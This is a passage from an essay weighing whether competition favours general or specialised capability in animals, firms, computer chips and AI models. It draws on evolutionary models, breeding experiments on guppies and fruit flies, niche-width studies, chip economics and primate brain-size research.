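Biologists and economists have built models of the same trade-off in animals. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, start with creatures that have no intelligence. Each creature chooses once in its life between two actions, with fixed probabilities that its offspring inherit. In their simulation, the creatures nest either in a valley, where the young survive sunny generations, or on a plateau, where they survive rainy ones. On average, three generations in four are sunny. A type that always chose the valley grew from 10 individuals to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then the first rain wiped it out. After 25 generations, the type that chose the valley three-quarters of the time numbered 174 million.

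Brennan and Lo then let choices correlate with outcomes, and they call this correlation intelligence, written *ρ* (rho). Suppose one action yields three offspring and the other yields one, and the action that yields three varies at random from one individual to the next. A creature that chooses blindly averages two offspring, one that always chooses correctly has three, and one in between averages *2 + ρ*. If intelligence doesn't itself reduce the number of offspring, the perfect choosers take over the population.

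If intelligence also reduces reproduction, the model subtracts that reduction from the correlation. Suppose the reduction is *ρ²*, so that average offspring are *2 + ρ − ρ²*. The best *ρ* is then 0.5, which gives 2.25 offspring. A creature with perfect judgement would average only two, the same as a creature choosing blindly. Brennan and Lo show that under plausible conditions a single finite level of intelligence wins, and that when intelligence reduces reproduction too much, the winners always take the same action. When the reduction also depends on other features of the surroundings, several levels of intelligence can grow equally fast and coexist.

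This supports the idea of a stopping point, but less strongly than it first appears to. Brennan and Lo count any behaviour that correlates with reproductive success as intelligence. Their own example of a costly intelligent behaviour is an animal repelling predators with chemicals or physical force, so their definition would include a skunk's spray. They also assume that no individual's choice affects anyone else's offspring, which rules out races for a single prize.

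### When learning pays

General capability includes the ability to learn quickly, and the biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that the advantage of learning depends on when the world changes. As Bergman and Feldman summarize his argument in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), learning helps with events that "change between generations and are regular within a generation". An animal can be born preferring the best food if that food is always the same, and yesterday's experience is useless if the best food changes every hour without any pattern. Learning helps when the animal's parents couldn't have known which food would be best, but the animal can find out and that food stays the best long enough for it to use what it learned.

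Whether an animal benefits from learning depends mostly on two probabilities. Fixity is how often the same action is best from one generation to the next, and reliability is how often an individual's experience points to the best action. An animal with a good inborn preference has a success rate equal to fixity, and an animal that follows its experience has a success rate equal to reliability. With fixity of 90% and reliability of 80%, the learner does worse even if learning takes no time or energy. With fixity of 50% and the same reliability, learning raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. As in the purchasing calculation, learning is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the loss, but here both are measured in offspring instead of dollars.

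Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, wrote that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves", and ran an experiment on fruit flies to find some. They varied fixity and reliability separately and let the flies evolve for 30 generations. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral dissertation that Stephens supervised, reports that the two variables together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. A changing environment was therefore not enough to favour learning, because experience also had to be a reliable guide.

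A second experiment in the dissertation bears even more closely on general capability. Over 40 generations, some fly populations lived where smells were reliable guides and others where colours were. The first group became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the second became better at learning about colours. Selection rewarded learning in both groups, but the flies evolved skill at learning particular things.

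The theory has gaps. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, a review, finds that "change" means markedly different things in different models and that few studies have yet tested those models directly. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add opportunity costs to the theory. While an animal is still learning which food is best, it is not making full use of that food.

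Under Stephens's condition, an AI system that learns quickly would have an advantage in an office whose software changes every year and then stays the same for months. Reading the same standard form every day requires little learning, so a cheaper system with the right behaviour built in would be enough.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

These models predict that cognition has drawbacks. To test this in living animals, a group at Uppsala University bred guppies for brain size. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The group started with three sets of 75 breeding pairs. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after death, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. In each set, offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest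 brains for their body size founded one line, and offspring of the 15 with the smallest founded another. After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9%.

The researchers then trained the fish to associate either two or four symbols with food. Large-brained females learned this better than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference among males. Male guppies care less about food than about females, so the 2014 study tested 36 males in a maze with a female at the end. Large-brained and small-brained males were equally slow on the first day. In the last three days of the two-week experiment, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average to find her, while small-brained males took 86.

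Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) recall in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* that the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. This fits Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler's expensive tissue hypothesis, according to which an animal has limited energy for its organs, so a larger brain must take energy from something else. A human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses over 20% of its energy.

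The 2015 study, however, tested for a similar sacrifice in males' sexual traits and found the reverse. Large-brained males had longer tails and nearly a third more iridescent colouring, and were in better condition when they lived in all-male groups. The trade-offs are therefore real but hard to predict from first principles, and a trait that seems to compete with the brain for energy may accompany a larger brain.

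There is also some doubt about what the larger brains were good for. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the claim that the fish with larger brains were better learners, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation, the large-brained fish had 15.4% larger brains and 11.9% more neurons than the small-brained ones. A later study tested 96 females from the seventh generation of the same lines on serial reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching and the animal has to keep relearning. The result is in the study's title, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*. Adapting to repeated change is closer to general capability than finding the way through one maze, so this result gives some reason to doubt that a larger brain brings flexibility.

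Aiello was wary of extending the results to other species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello noted that a variety of trade-offs can support a large brain and called for similar work in mammals such as mice. Comparisons between wild species, discussed later, have to provide part of the missing evidence.

Two generations of breeding were enough to separate the lines, so the wild guppies they came from must already have carried plenty of heritable variation in brain size. Natural selection could have produced larger brains from that variation but hadn't. The most likely explanation is that wild guppies were already near the point where a larger brain brings no net benefit.

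### Breeding fruit flies that learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies directly for learning. They offered flies two surfaces on which to lay eggs, one of them bitter, and bred from the flies that still avoided that surface after the bitterness was gone. The descendants learned faster and remembered longer. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from the fast-learning lines did worse than ordinary larvae when competing for scarce food, whether or not they ever used their ability to learn.

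Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, compared flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same genetic type that didn't, and found that using the ability to learn also reduced fitness. An animal thus loses some fitness by growing and maintaining the machinery for learning, and loses more when it learns something.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for learning lived shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that populations that adapted to poor food also became worse learners. The second result is a particular problem for the ratchet claim, because hard conditions alone lowered the flies' learning ability, without anyone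 breeding them for poor learning. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of this work, suggests that such trade-offs may be why fruit flies "have not fully used up their evolutionary potential for learning ability".

Adaptation to poor food reduced flies' ability to learn, but competition for mates seems to help maintain it. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment by Kawecki and Brian Hollis in which male flies, which normally fight rivals and pursue females, lived in enforced monogamy. After a few dozen generations without that rivalry, the flies had become worse at learning. In each case, the effect on learning depended on what the competition rewarded.

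The disadvantages may also be smaller in other species. *What are the costs of learning?*, a study of parasitic wasps bred for fast learning, found no loss of lifespan, fat reserves, body size or fertility. But when the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the ability gradually declined toward its old level, and faster than in lines where they had only relaxed the selection. The researchers read this as a sign of a constant disadvantage too small for their direct measurements to detect, but even a disadvantage that small can reverse a gain once selection stops favoring it.

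Breeding for learning doesn't always work, either. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes a fruit fly experiment in which the flies' climbing changed instead. Selecting on a test score can change a heritable trait other than the one the test was meant to measure.

### One training run, millions of copies

Each of these animals has to grow its own brain and can't pass a finished one to its offspring, whereas a developer can train an AI model once and then run millions of copies of it. This spreads the cost of training over all the copies, but each copy still adds its full running cost.

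The simple model can accommodate this. Let *b* be the one-time cost of building a unit of capability, *n* the number of copies that share it, and *r* the running cost of that unit for each copy. The cost per unit of capability is then

*k = b/n + r*

If *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, an animal (*n* = 1) has a cost of 1.5 per unit and a best level of about 5.7. A program with a million copies has a cost of almost exactly 0.5 per unit and a best level of 19. Copying alone more than triples the level of capability worth having, so the animal experiments probably understate the level that competition among AI systems can sustain. But once there are many copies, reducing the cost of building the program hardly helps. Eliminating that cost would leave the best level at 19, whereas halving the running cost would raise it to 39.

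Another difference is that a guppy's brain burns energy even while the fish rests, whereas a stored model uses almost none when nobody is running it. When the model runs, abilities it doesn't need add computation to every answer if they make the network larger. Many current designs reduce this burden by activating only part of the network at a time. Unlike the guppy, a company isn't bound by a fixed energy budget. If a more capable system would earn more than it costs, the company can borrow money to buy more computing power without cutting anything else.

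Training can be so expensive that the number of copies matters after all. Suppose *b* is a million instead of 1, and one model serves a market of a million copies. The cost per unit is again 1.5, and the best level is again about 5.7. If two rivals split the market and each trains its own model, each spreads its training cost over half as many copies. The cost per unit rises to 2.5 and the best level falls to 3. With ten rivals the cost is 10.5, and no capability is worth building. More competition can thus lower the level of capability a market supports, even when customers value it as much as before. The effect disappears if the rivals adapt one shared model, as Intercom did when it built Apex on a model that had already learned language, because they can then spread most of the training cost over the whole market.

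## When generalists beat specialists

The fitness model above treats capability as one quantity. Breadth doesn't fit that treatment well, because a system may get worse at one task by getting better at another. The ratchet claim's second premise, that general capability raises a type's success, holds for breadth only where doing passably in many settings beats doing very well in a few. In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins worked out that this depends on how sharply ability in one setting trades off against ability in another, and on whether settings vary from place to place or from time to time.

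Suppose there are two settings, A and B. Each generation, a specialist population multiplies by 1.5 in A and by 0.5 in B, while a generalist population multiplies by 1.1 in both. If the setting is always A, 1,000 specialists become about 3.3 million after 20 generations, while 1,000 generalists become only about 6,700. Specialists do equally well in a mixed world if they can find A and stay there. But if A and B alternate, the specialist population multiplies by 0.75 (1.5 × 0.5) every two generations, which is equivalent to about 0.87 per generation. After 20 generations, there are only about 56 specialists, compared with the same 6,700 generalists.

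Specialists do better when settings vary from place to place than when they vary from generation to generation. If A and B exist side by side and each newborn lands in one at random, a lineage grows by the ordinary average of its rates in the two settings. The specialist then overtakes the generalist once more than 60% of newborns land in A. If a whole generation meets the same setting, as in a drought, the specialist needs A in about 72% of generations, because a bad generation shrinks the entire lineage at once. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, call the first kind individual-level variation and the second population-level variation.

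To see why the shape of the trade-off matters, suppose there is also a mirror-image specialist that multiplies by 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B. An even mix of the two specialists averages 1.0 in either setting. The trade-off is weak in Levins's sense if the generalist beats that average, as it does at 1.1, and strong if it falls short, as it would at 0.95.

| Type | Always A | Newborns split evenly between A and B | A and B alternate |
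|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Generalist, weak trade-off | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Generalist, strong trade-off | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lineage that is always half A-specialists, half B-specialists | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under a strong trade-off, the mixed lineage in the bottom row does best when settings alternate, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. It works only if a single lineage restores the even split every generation, since two separate specialist lineages would each shrink at 0.87. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give the example of frogs that lay eggs in ponds that may dry up. Tadpoles that mature late become bigger frogs, but the pond may dry up and kill them first. For some mixtures of wet and dry years, a frog does better if some of its tadpoles mature at 34 days and the rest at 48 than if they all mature at some age in between.

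If breadth costs nothing, so that the generalist also multiplies by 1.5 in A, the specialist has no setting left in which it wins.

Other details of the environment can determine whether generalists or specialists win. Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka (2026), in *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles*, model microbes whose food arrives at irregular intervals. Cells that grow fast when there is food tend to die faster when there is none. Either the generalist or a pair of specialists can dominate, and changing the strength of this trade-off is enough to switch the outcome.

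Many AI buyers can choose which system handles each task, much as some animals can choose their habitat. A company that needs transcription can send its recordings to a transcription model, which never has to process a legal contract. Breadth is worth most to buyers who can't predict which tasks will come up, or can't replace a system quickly when their tasks change. A change in habitat can wipe out an animal lineage. Software is quick to replace, so a similar change in demand may cost the buyer only a new subscription, though it could still ruin the specialized model's developer.

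### Whether breadth has a cost

Levins assumed the trade-off, and biologists have since tested for it in the laboratory. Rees Kassen reviewed the early selection experiments in 2002 and found that specialists usually evolve in constant conditions and generalists in variable ones. The evidence that adapting to one set of conditions reduces fitness in others was much less clear.

Some experiments do find the expected trade-off between breadth and performance. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, Legros and Koella (2010) let a parasite evolve for 13 generations on one of four genetic lines of mosquito, on a mixture of all four, or on the four in turn. Parasites that had evolved on a single line infected that line best and the others worst, while those from the varied treatments had middling success on every line. But *Fluctuating selection facilitates the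 discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast* (2023) reports that changing conditions help yeast populations find broadly useful adaptations that are otherwise hard to reach.

Other experiments find no cost. A virus called phi-6 normally infects one kind of bacterium, and single mutations can let it infect others. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) reports that many of these mutations make the virus grow worse on its usual host, but some have no effect on its growth there and a few improve it. Further evolution can also repair the damage from a mutation that lets the virus infect new hosts. If such "no-cost" generalists exist, it is puzzling that they haven't replaced the specialists.

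Bono and colleagues suggest that generalists lose to specialists because they adapt more slowly. Suppose a mutation raises growth by 10% in one setting and has no effect elsewhere. In a specialist that lives only in that setting, carriers of the mutation grow 10% faster than their relatives, and the mutation takes about 48 generations to rise from 1% of the population to half. In a generalist that divides its time equally among that setting and four others, the average advantage is only 2%, so the same rise takes about 230 generations. A generalist also can't use mutations that help in one setting and do harm in another, at least until further mutations compensate. In the phi-6 experiments, specialists adapted faster to their usual host than generalists that had to live on two. Nobody had tested the general hypothesis directly when Bono and colleagues proposed it.

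AI developers face a similar problem. A change that improves a general model's programming is unwelcome if it worsens the model's medical advice, whereas Intercom needed Apex to improve only at customer support. But unlike natural selection, engineers can deliberately target many abilities at once, so the delay is probably smaller for a well-funded general model than for a virus.

Generalists, including AI systems, may also show no trade-off between tasks because they still have room to improve at all of them. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of work on pathogens, describes a study of yeast in which the best performer on each metabolic function was a specialist, and no strain could be the best at everything. But many strains can fall short of what yeast is capable of, and these can improve at several functions together. Suppose a system's scores on two tasks can never add up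 to more than 10. A system that scores 3 on each can rise to 4 on each without losing skill at either, but once it reaches 5 on each, it can improve at one only by getting worse at the other. The review also notes that laboratory populations usually have plenty of food, which may hide trade-offs that would matter in the wild.

### Restaurants, cars and beer

Sociologists have used Levins's analysis to explain which companies survive. In 1977 Michael Hannan and John Freeman defined a firm's niche width as the range of resources it depends on. They called an environment fine-grained if its conditions swing back and forth in many short episodes, and coarse-grained if the swings are few and long. They predicted that when trade-offs are strong, specialists would fail less often than generalists in fine-grained environments, however large the swings, because a specialist can wait out a short slump.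 In coarse-grained environments, they expected specialists to do better if the swings are small and generalists to do better if they are large.

Freeman and Hannan tested this in 1983 on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, counting a restaurant as a specialist if it had a short menu built around one type of food. The results strongly supported the predictions for coarse grain and weakly supported those for fine grain, according to AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*. A critic, Herriott, later pointed out that where trade-offs are strong and swings are large and slow, a generalist made up of specialist parts should win, like the frog that produces two kinds of tadpole. Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants are too simple for that. A company that sells several AI models is complex enough, so its best response to uncertain demand may be a broad range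 of narrow products.

Rivals also matter, as a study of car makers in France, Germany and Britain between 1885 and 1981 makes clear. Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001), in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, measured each maker's niche by the range of engine sizes it offered and counted how many other makers' ranges overlapped with it. Allowing for size, age and much else, makers with wider ranges went out of business less often, though the effect was not statistically significant in Germany. Makers with more overlapping rivals failed more often in all three countries. For France the two effects combine as

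*risk of failure = baseline × exp(−0.06w + 0.005n)*

where *w* is the range in thousands of cubic centimetres and *n* is the number of overlapping rivals. A pure specialist with no rivals has the baseline risk. In the crowded centre of the market, with 100 rivals, the specialist's risk is 65% higher. A generalist with a range of 5,000 cc and the same 100 rivals has a risk 22% above the baseline, so it is better off than the specialist next to it but worse off than one that has a quiet corner to itself. If all but two of the generalist's rivals disappear, its risk falls to 25% below the baseline. Breadth protected a car maker best when few competitors were left, which is awkward for the idea that open competition favours it.

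A company with a narrow product range could also be large. Ford sold over 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, offering only one engine at a time, and for part of that period it held more than half of the world market.

In 1985 Glenn Carroll proposed resource partitioning, a theory whose core idea is that specialists benefit when generalists become few and large. Large firms compete for the centre of a market, where most customers are and where large-scale production is cheapest. The survivors grow as their rivals disappear, leaving the customers at the edges to specialists. American beer is the standard example. Between 1947 and 2001 the number of traditional lager brewers fell from 421 to 24, and the four largest raised their share of domestic beer from 17% to 94%. Small craft breweries spread as the industry consolidated.

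Later evidence from beer supports the same conclusion. After the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American operations in 2008, researchers writing for the Cato Institute (2023) tracked sales in 1,088 grocery stores across 36 states. They found more active craft brewers, with a larger share of the market, where the market had become more concentrated. Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn (2002) found in *Resource distributions and market partitioning* that concentrated markets for Dutch daily newspapers also suited specialist papers, provided that readers had not become completely alike.

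Specialised AI models may find less room beside a few giant developers of frontier models than craft brewers found beside large brewers, for two reasons. First, part of craft beer's appeal was hostility to mass production. Carroll told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) that microbrewers "thought that beer had become disgusting", but few people feel that way about a spreadsheet formula written by a general model. Second, a large brewer has to brew a different beer to please an unusual customer, whereas a general model may need only different instructions. Specialists are more likely to find room where instructions can't easily meet a customer's needs, such as when the customer has private data or needs to run the model on their own small device.

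### Leaving the general-purpose chip

General and specialised designs have already competed in computer chips. Early electronic devices were built for specific tasks, and even the ENIAC of 1946, which could in theory compute anything, needed rewiring for each new calculation. Computers that could store their instructions removed that need, and for decades universal processors, which can run any program, largely displaced specialised designs. Sales funded improvements, which attracted more buyers, and performance rose about 400,000-fold from 1971.

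Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this process has gone into reverse. Their explanation starts with a buyer who can spend the same amount either on one specialised chip or on a series of universal chips, each better than the last, over *T* years. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more work over the whole period:

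*Pₛ × T > ∫₀ᵀ Pᵤ eʳᵗ dt*

Here *Pₛ* is the performance of the specialised chip, *Pᵤ* is the starting performance of the universal chip, and *r* is the rate at which universal chips improve. *T* is longer when the specialised chip costs more, because the same money would have bought more years of universal chips.

Suppose the specialised chip starts out twice as fast. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, as they did at their peak, the specialised chip is worth buying only if it costs less than about 3.2 years' worth of universal chips. If they improve by 8% a year, as they did from 2008 to 2013, that limit rises to about 16 years' worth.

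Designing a specialised chip with leading technology cost about $80 million in 2018, so the number of chips sold also matters. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that a chip twice as fast as a universal chip had to sell about a million copies to pay off when universal chips improved by 48% a year, but only 81,000 when they improved by 8%. For a chip 100 times faster, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000. Users with small or rapidly changing needs have to stay with universal chips, which fits Levins's analysis.

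Bitcoin mining is the purest case. Miners earn money by repeating one calculation, SHA-256, more times per unit of electricity than their rivals. Anyone can take part, nobody decides who wins, and the calculation has stayed the same since 2009. In Levins's terms, the task is always A. Miners began with ordinary processors, moved to graphics chips, and from 2013 switched to chips that can only compute SHA-256. This very open competition eliminated general capability from mining hardware almost completely in about four years.

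The developers of Monero, another cryptocurrency, kept ordinary computers competitive by varying the mining calculation. From 2018 they changed it about every six months, so that a specialised chip would soon be useless. In 2019 they adopted a calculation that consists largely of running randomly generated programs, which general-purpose processors do well.

Chips for AI fall between these extremes. A graphics chip can do fewer things than a universal processor, but Nvidia estimated in 2017 that such a chip could speed up one deep-learning program more than 35-fold. The most general AI models run on hardware that has been specialized for them, which works because nearly all of their abilities use the same few kinds of arithmetic.

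### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that the same thing will happen to AI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The four researchers, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, first argue that humans are not general, because they are good at what their ancestors needed for survival and can't perceive most of what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

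Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that limited resources favour specialists. As a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task harms performance on another. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that task, and they doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match it. Many large models send each input through only some of their internal parts, which they read as an admission that specialisation works better.

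They apply the argument directly to competition, writing that selection in markets, as in nature, favours whatever suits the local conditions, and that customers will neglect models that are too expensive or not accurate enough in the fields that matter. If this is right, the ratchet claim is nearly backwards about breadth.

Their mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. A similar result applies to learning. Suppose a program reads the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Across the eight possible strings, every program is right exactly four times, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. A program that guesses repetition,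 with 0 after 00 and 1 after 11, therefore does no better than one that guesses the opposite.

The theorem holds because its average gives every string equal weight. That limits its use here, because some strings are more likely than others in the real world. If the digits record whether it rained each day, for example, a program that predicts repetition will do better than the others year after year, because wet days tend to follow wet days. Most of the problems in the theorem's average are noise that nobody would pay to have solved. The theorem does rule out a system that is best at everything computable, but no customers are asking for one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a related objection when he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind, which may be true but doesn't help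 show that a specialist wins at the tasks people care about.

The argument from limited energy is better, and it doesn't need the theorem. Its weak point is the assumption that training on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to spend on ten tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, a generalist gets 10 units for each task, while a specialist with the same budget gets 100 for its one task. Now suppose that some training, such as on language and arithmetic, counts in full toward every task. The developer can spend 80 units on that and 2 on each task, which gives the generalist 82 useful units for every task. The specialist is still ahead with 100. But if ten specialists had to share the 100 units, each learning language from scratch, they would have only 10 each. Whether specialists win "at similar resources" therefore depends on whether each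 one gets the generalist's full budget or they all share it.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with shared structure can help one another and that breadth is not bad in itself. In place of general intelligence, they propose aiming for an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond those. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Quick learning across many kinds of task is one form of general capability as defined at the start, so they are arguing against one form of generality and for another. The theorem applies equally to the form they prefer, because averaged over all possible problems no learner is faster than any other. They avoid this problem by counting only useful tasks, and anyone who defends broad performance can do the same.

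A narrower prediction still seems plausible. Selection may first favour systems that can learn almost anything, and then favour copies of them that have each specialised in one task. Intercom's Apex is already an example.

### Specialised and general models compared

AI models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying measure accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in their scores. A model that was better at mathematics, for example, was usually better at general knowledge too. This is hard to reconcile with the view that improving one ability weakens the rest.

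However, scores could rise together across tasks even if every model faced steep trade-offs at its own size, because larger models with more training do better at nearly everything. The yeast study suggests that models may also still be far from the limit of what their size allows, and can improve at many tasks together until they approach it. Measuring how much breadth hurts performance on a single task would require training a broad model and a narrow one of the same size, with the same computing power, and comparing them on the narrow model's task. AlphaFold's success isn't such a test, because nobody built a generalist of equal size and trained it on the same protein data.

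Student contests offer a rougher comparison. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into a formal language. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems working in ordinary English. Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with strategies written specially for the contest, and it finished around the middle of the field under contest rules. The company's later model, o3, scored well enough for a gold medal on the same problems without such strategies.

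The resources were unequal in both cases. The general models came later and had more computing power, and Gemini had received extra training in mathematics. Still, the contests illustrate how briefly a specialist's lead can last. Thompson and Spanuth's condition applies here with little change: the faster general models improve, the larger a specialist's initial advantage must be to justify the work of building it. An advantage is hard to keep for three years when general models improve as fast as they have lately. If their progress slowed as that of universal chips did, many specialised models that aren't worth building today would become worthwhile.

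A developer who made a specialist from a general model can get around this by starting again from a better general model when one appears, just as the designer of a specialised chip can use the newest factory. The developer then has to pay for the specialised training again, and check each time whether the new general model already does the job without it.

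## Animals that gained and kept costly brains

Human evolution is the usual example of competition producing general capability. Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years, and *What General Intelligence Requires* credits the generality of human thought partly to social competition. Biologists have tested this idea by comparing brain sizes across thousands of species and, more recently, by simulating the evolution of the human brain. In their results, competition plays a smaller part than the ratchet claim requires. Larger brains seem to have evolved where animals had enough energy to support them and where more skill kept bringing in more food, whether or not the animals had clever rivals.

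### Paying for a brain

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy in adults, but this share peaks at about two-thirds in childhood, according to Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. An animal can't cut its brain's energy use when food runs short, and an interruption in the energy supply can do lasting damage.

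In 2009, Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed the expensive brain hypothesis, in which a lineage can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, provided the supply lasts through lean seasons, or by spending less energy on digestion, growth or reproduction. This is broader than Aiello and Wheeler's expensive tissue hypothesis, in which a larger brain takes its energy from other organs. If Isler and van Schaik are right, brain size depends on how much energy a lineage can supply to the brain as well as on how useful a bigger brain would be.

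This helps to explain why brain size differs so much between animals that would all benefit from a larger brain. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) report in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that larger-brained species find more new ways to get food, avoid predators better, and more often survive when people release them in unfamiliar places. These benefits alone don't explain the differences in brain size, because social carnivores and monkeys face similar cognitive demands but have brains of different sizes, even after allowing for body size.

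The problem is worst for the young. A brain becomes useful only after a long period of growth and practice, and it uses energy throughout. Young mammals also have larger brains for their size than adults do and are worse at finding food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem, and they argue that parents solve it by supplying the energy until the brain's benefits cover its energy use.

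The best evidence linking parental care to larger brains comes from birds. Species whose chicks hatch helpless and are fed by their parents have larger brains as adults, relative to body size, than species whose chicks find their own food almost at once. Across 1,176 bird species, those that fed their young for longer tended to have larger brains. Among mammals, care from fathers predicts brain size more strongly than care from other helpers, perhaps because fathers are more dependable. Sharks and rays whose mothers nourish the embryo beyond the yolk also have larger brains, although this pattern does not hold in the largest species.

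In the study of 1,176 birds, the effects of most factors usually used to explain large brains, including group size and lasting social bonds, almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for parental provisioning. The exceptions were behaviours that directly affect an animal's energy balance, such as long-distance migration. Cause may run both ways, since clever parents may also be better at feeding their young. But if van Schaik and colleagues are right, a lineage whose young must feed themselves can face fierce competition and still "remain caught in rather low-cognition niches", because its young cannot get the energy a bigger brain needs in its first years.

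### What brain size measures

Researchers can't give intelligence tests to a thousand species of bird, so most of this research measures brains. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, a review of 44 comparative studies of primates, found that most used either relative brain size or the neocortex ratio. The neocortex is a part of the brain important for memory, learning and processing information, and the ratio is its volume divided by that of the rest of the brain.

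Both are rough guides to cognition. Species with larger brains for their body size tend to learn better and show more self-control. But brains also process the senses and control movement, and some fish have unusually large brains because they sense electric fields. Neurons are packed more tightly in some groups of animals than in others, so two brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the expensive brain hypothesis still holds after correcting for neuron density, but that doesn't make brain size a good measure of breadth.

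Another defect of relative brain size is that it rises when the body shrinks, even if the brain doesn't grow. This matters for the human model below.

### Clever companions or scattered fruit

The social explanation comes closest to the ratchet claim. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates need intelligence mainly to deal with one another, and in 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence*. An ape that can deceive its companions or form useful alliances gets more food and more mates. Its descendants spread, so the next generation must be cleverer still to outwit its companions. Finding food on a tree doesn't create this growing need for intelligence, because the food gets no harder to find as apes become more intelligent.

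Robin Dunbar published the best-known evidence in 1992. Across 38 primate genera, those living in larger groups had higher neocortex ratios, while the share of fruit in the diet made no visible difference. This became the social brain hypothesis, the leading explanation of primate intelligence for about twenty years.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) reversed the result with a much larger comparison, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size after accounting for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also contains more energy, which would help to feed the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary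 drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls starting the project after noticing that two earlier studies contradicted each other. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species where several males and several females mate in the same group. Both studies presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, which suggests that the hypothesis was too loosely defined to be disproved.

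The dietary result was not robust either. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested all 63 combinations of six common explanatory variables, including group size, lifespan and fruit in the diet, on 40 primate species. Whether a variable seemed to matter often depended on which others were included. When they repeated the 2017 study with updated diet data, the effect of fruit was no longer statistically significant. The effect of group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements. They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the human group size of 150 that Dunbar had predicted from primate data, and got 22, with a margin of error from almost zero to more than 300 million.

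One reason for this instability is that body size alone accounts for over 90% of the differences in brain size between primates. The competing explanations concern only the small remainder, and researchers have few species to test them on and variables that tend to rise and fall together.

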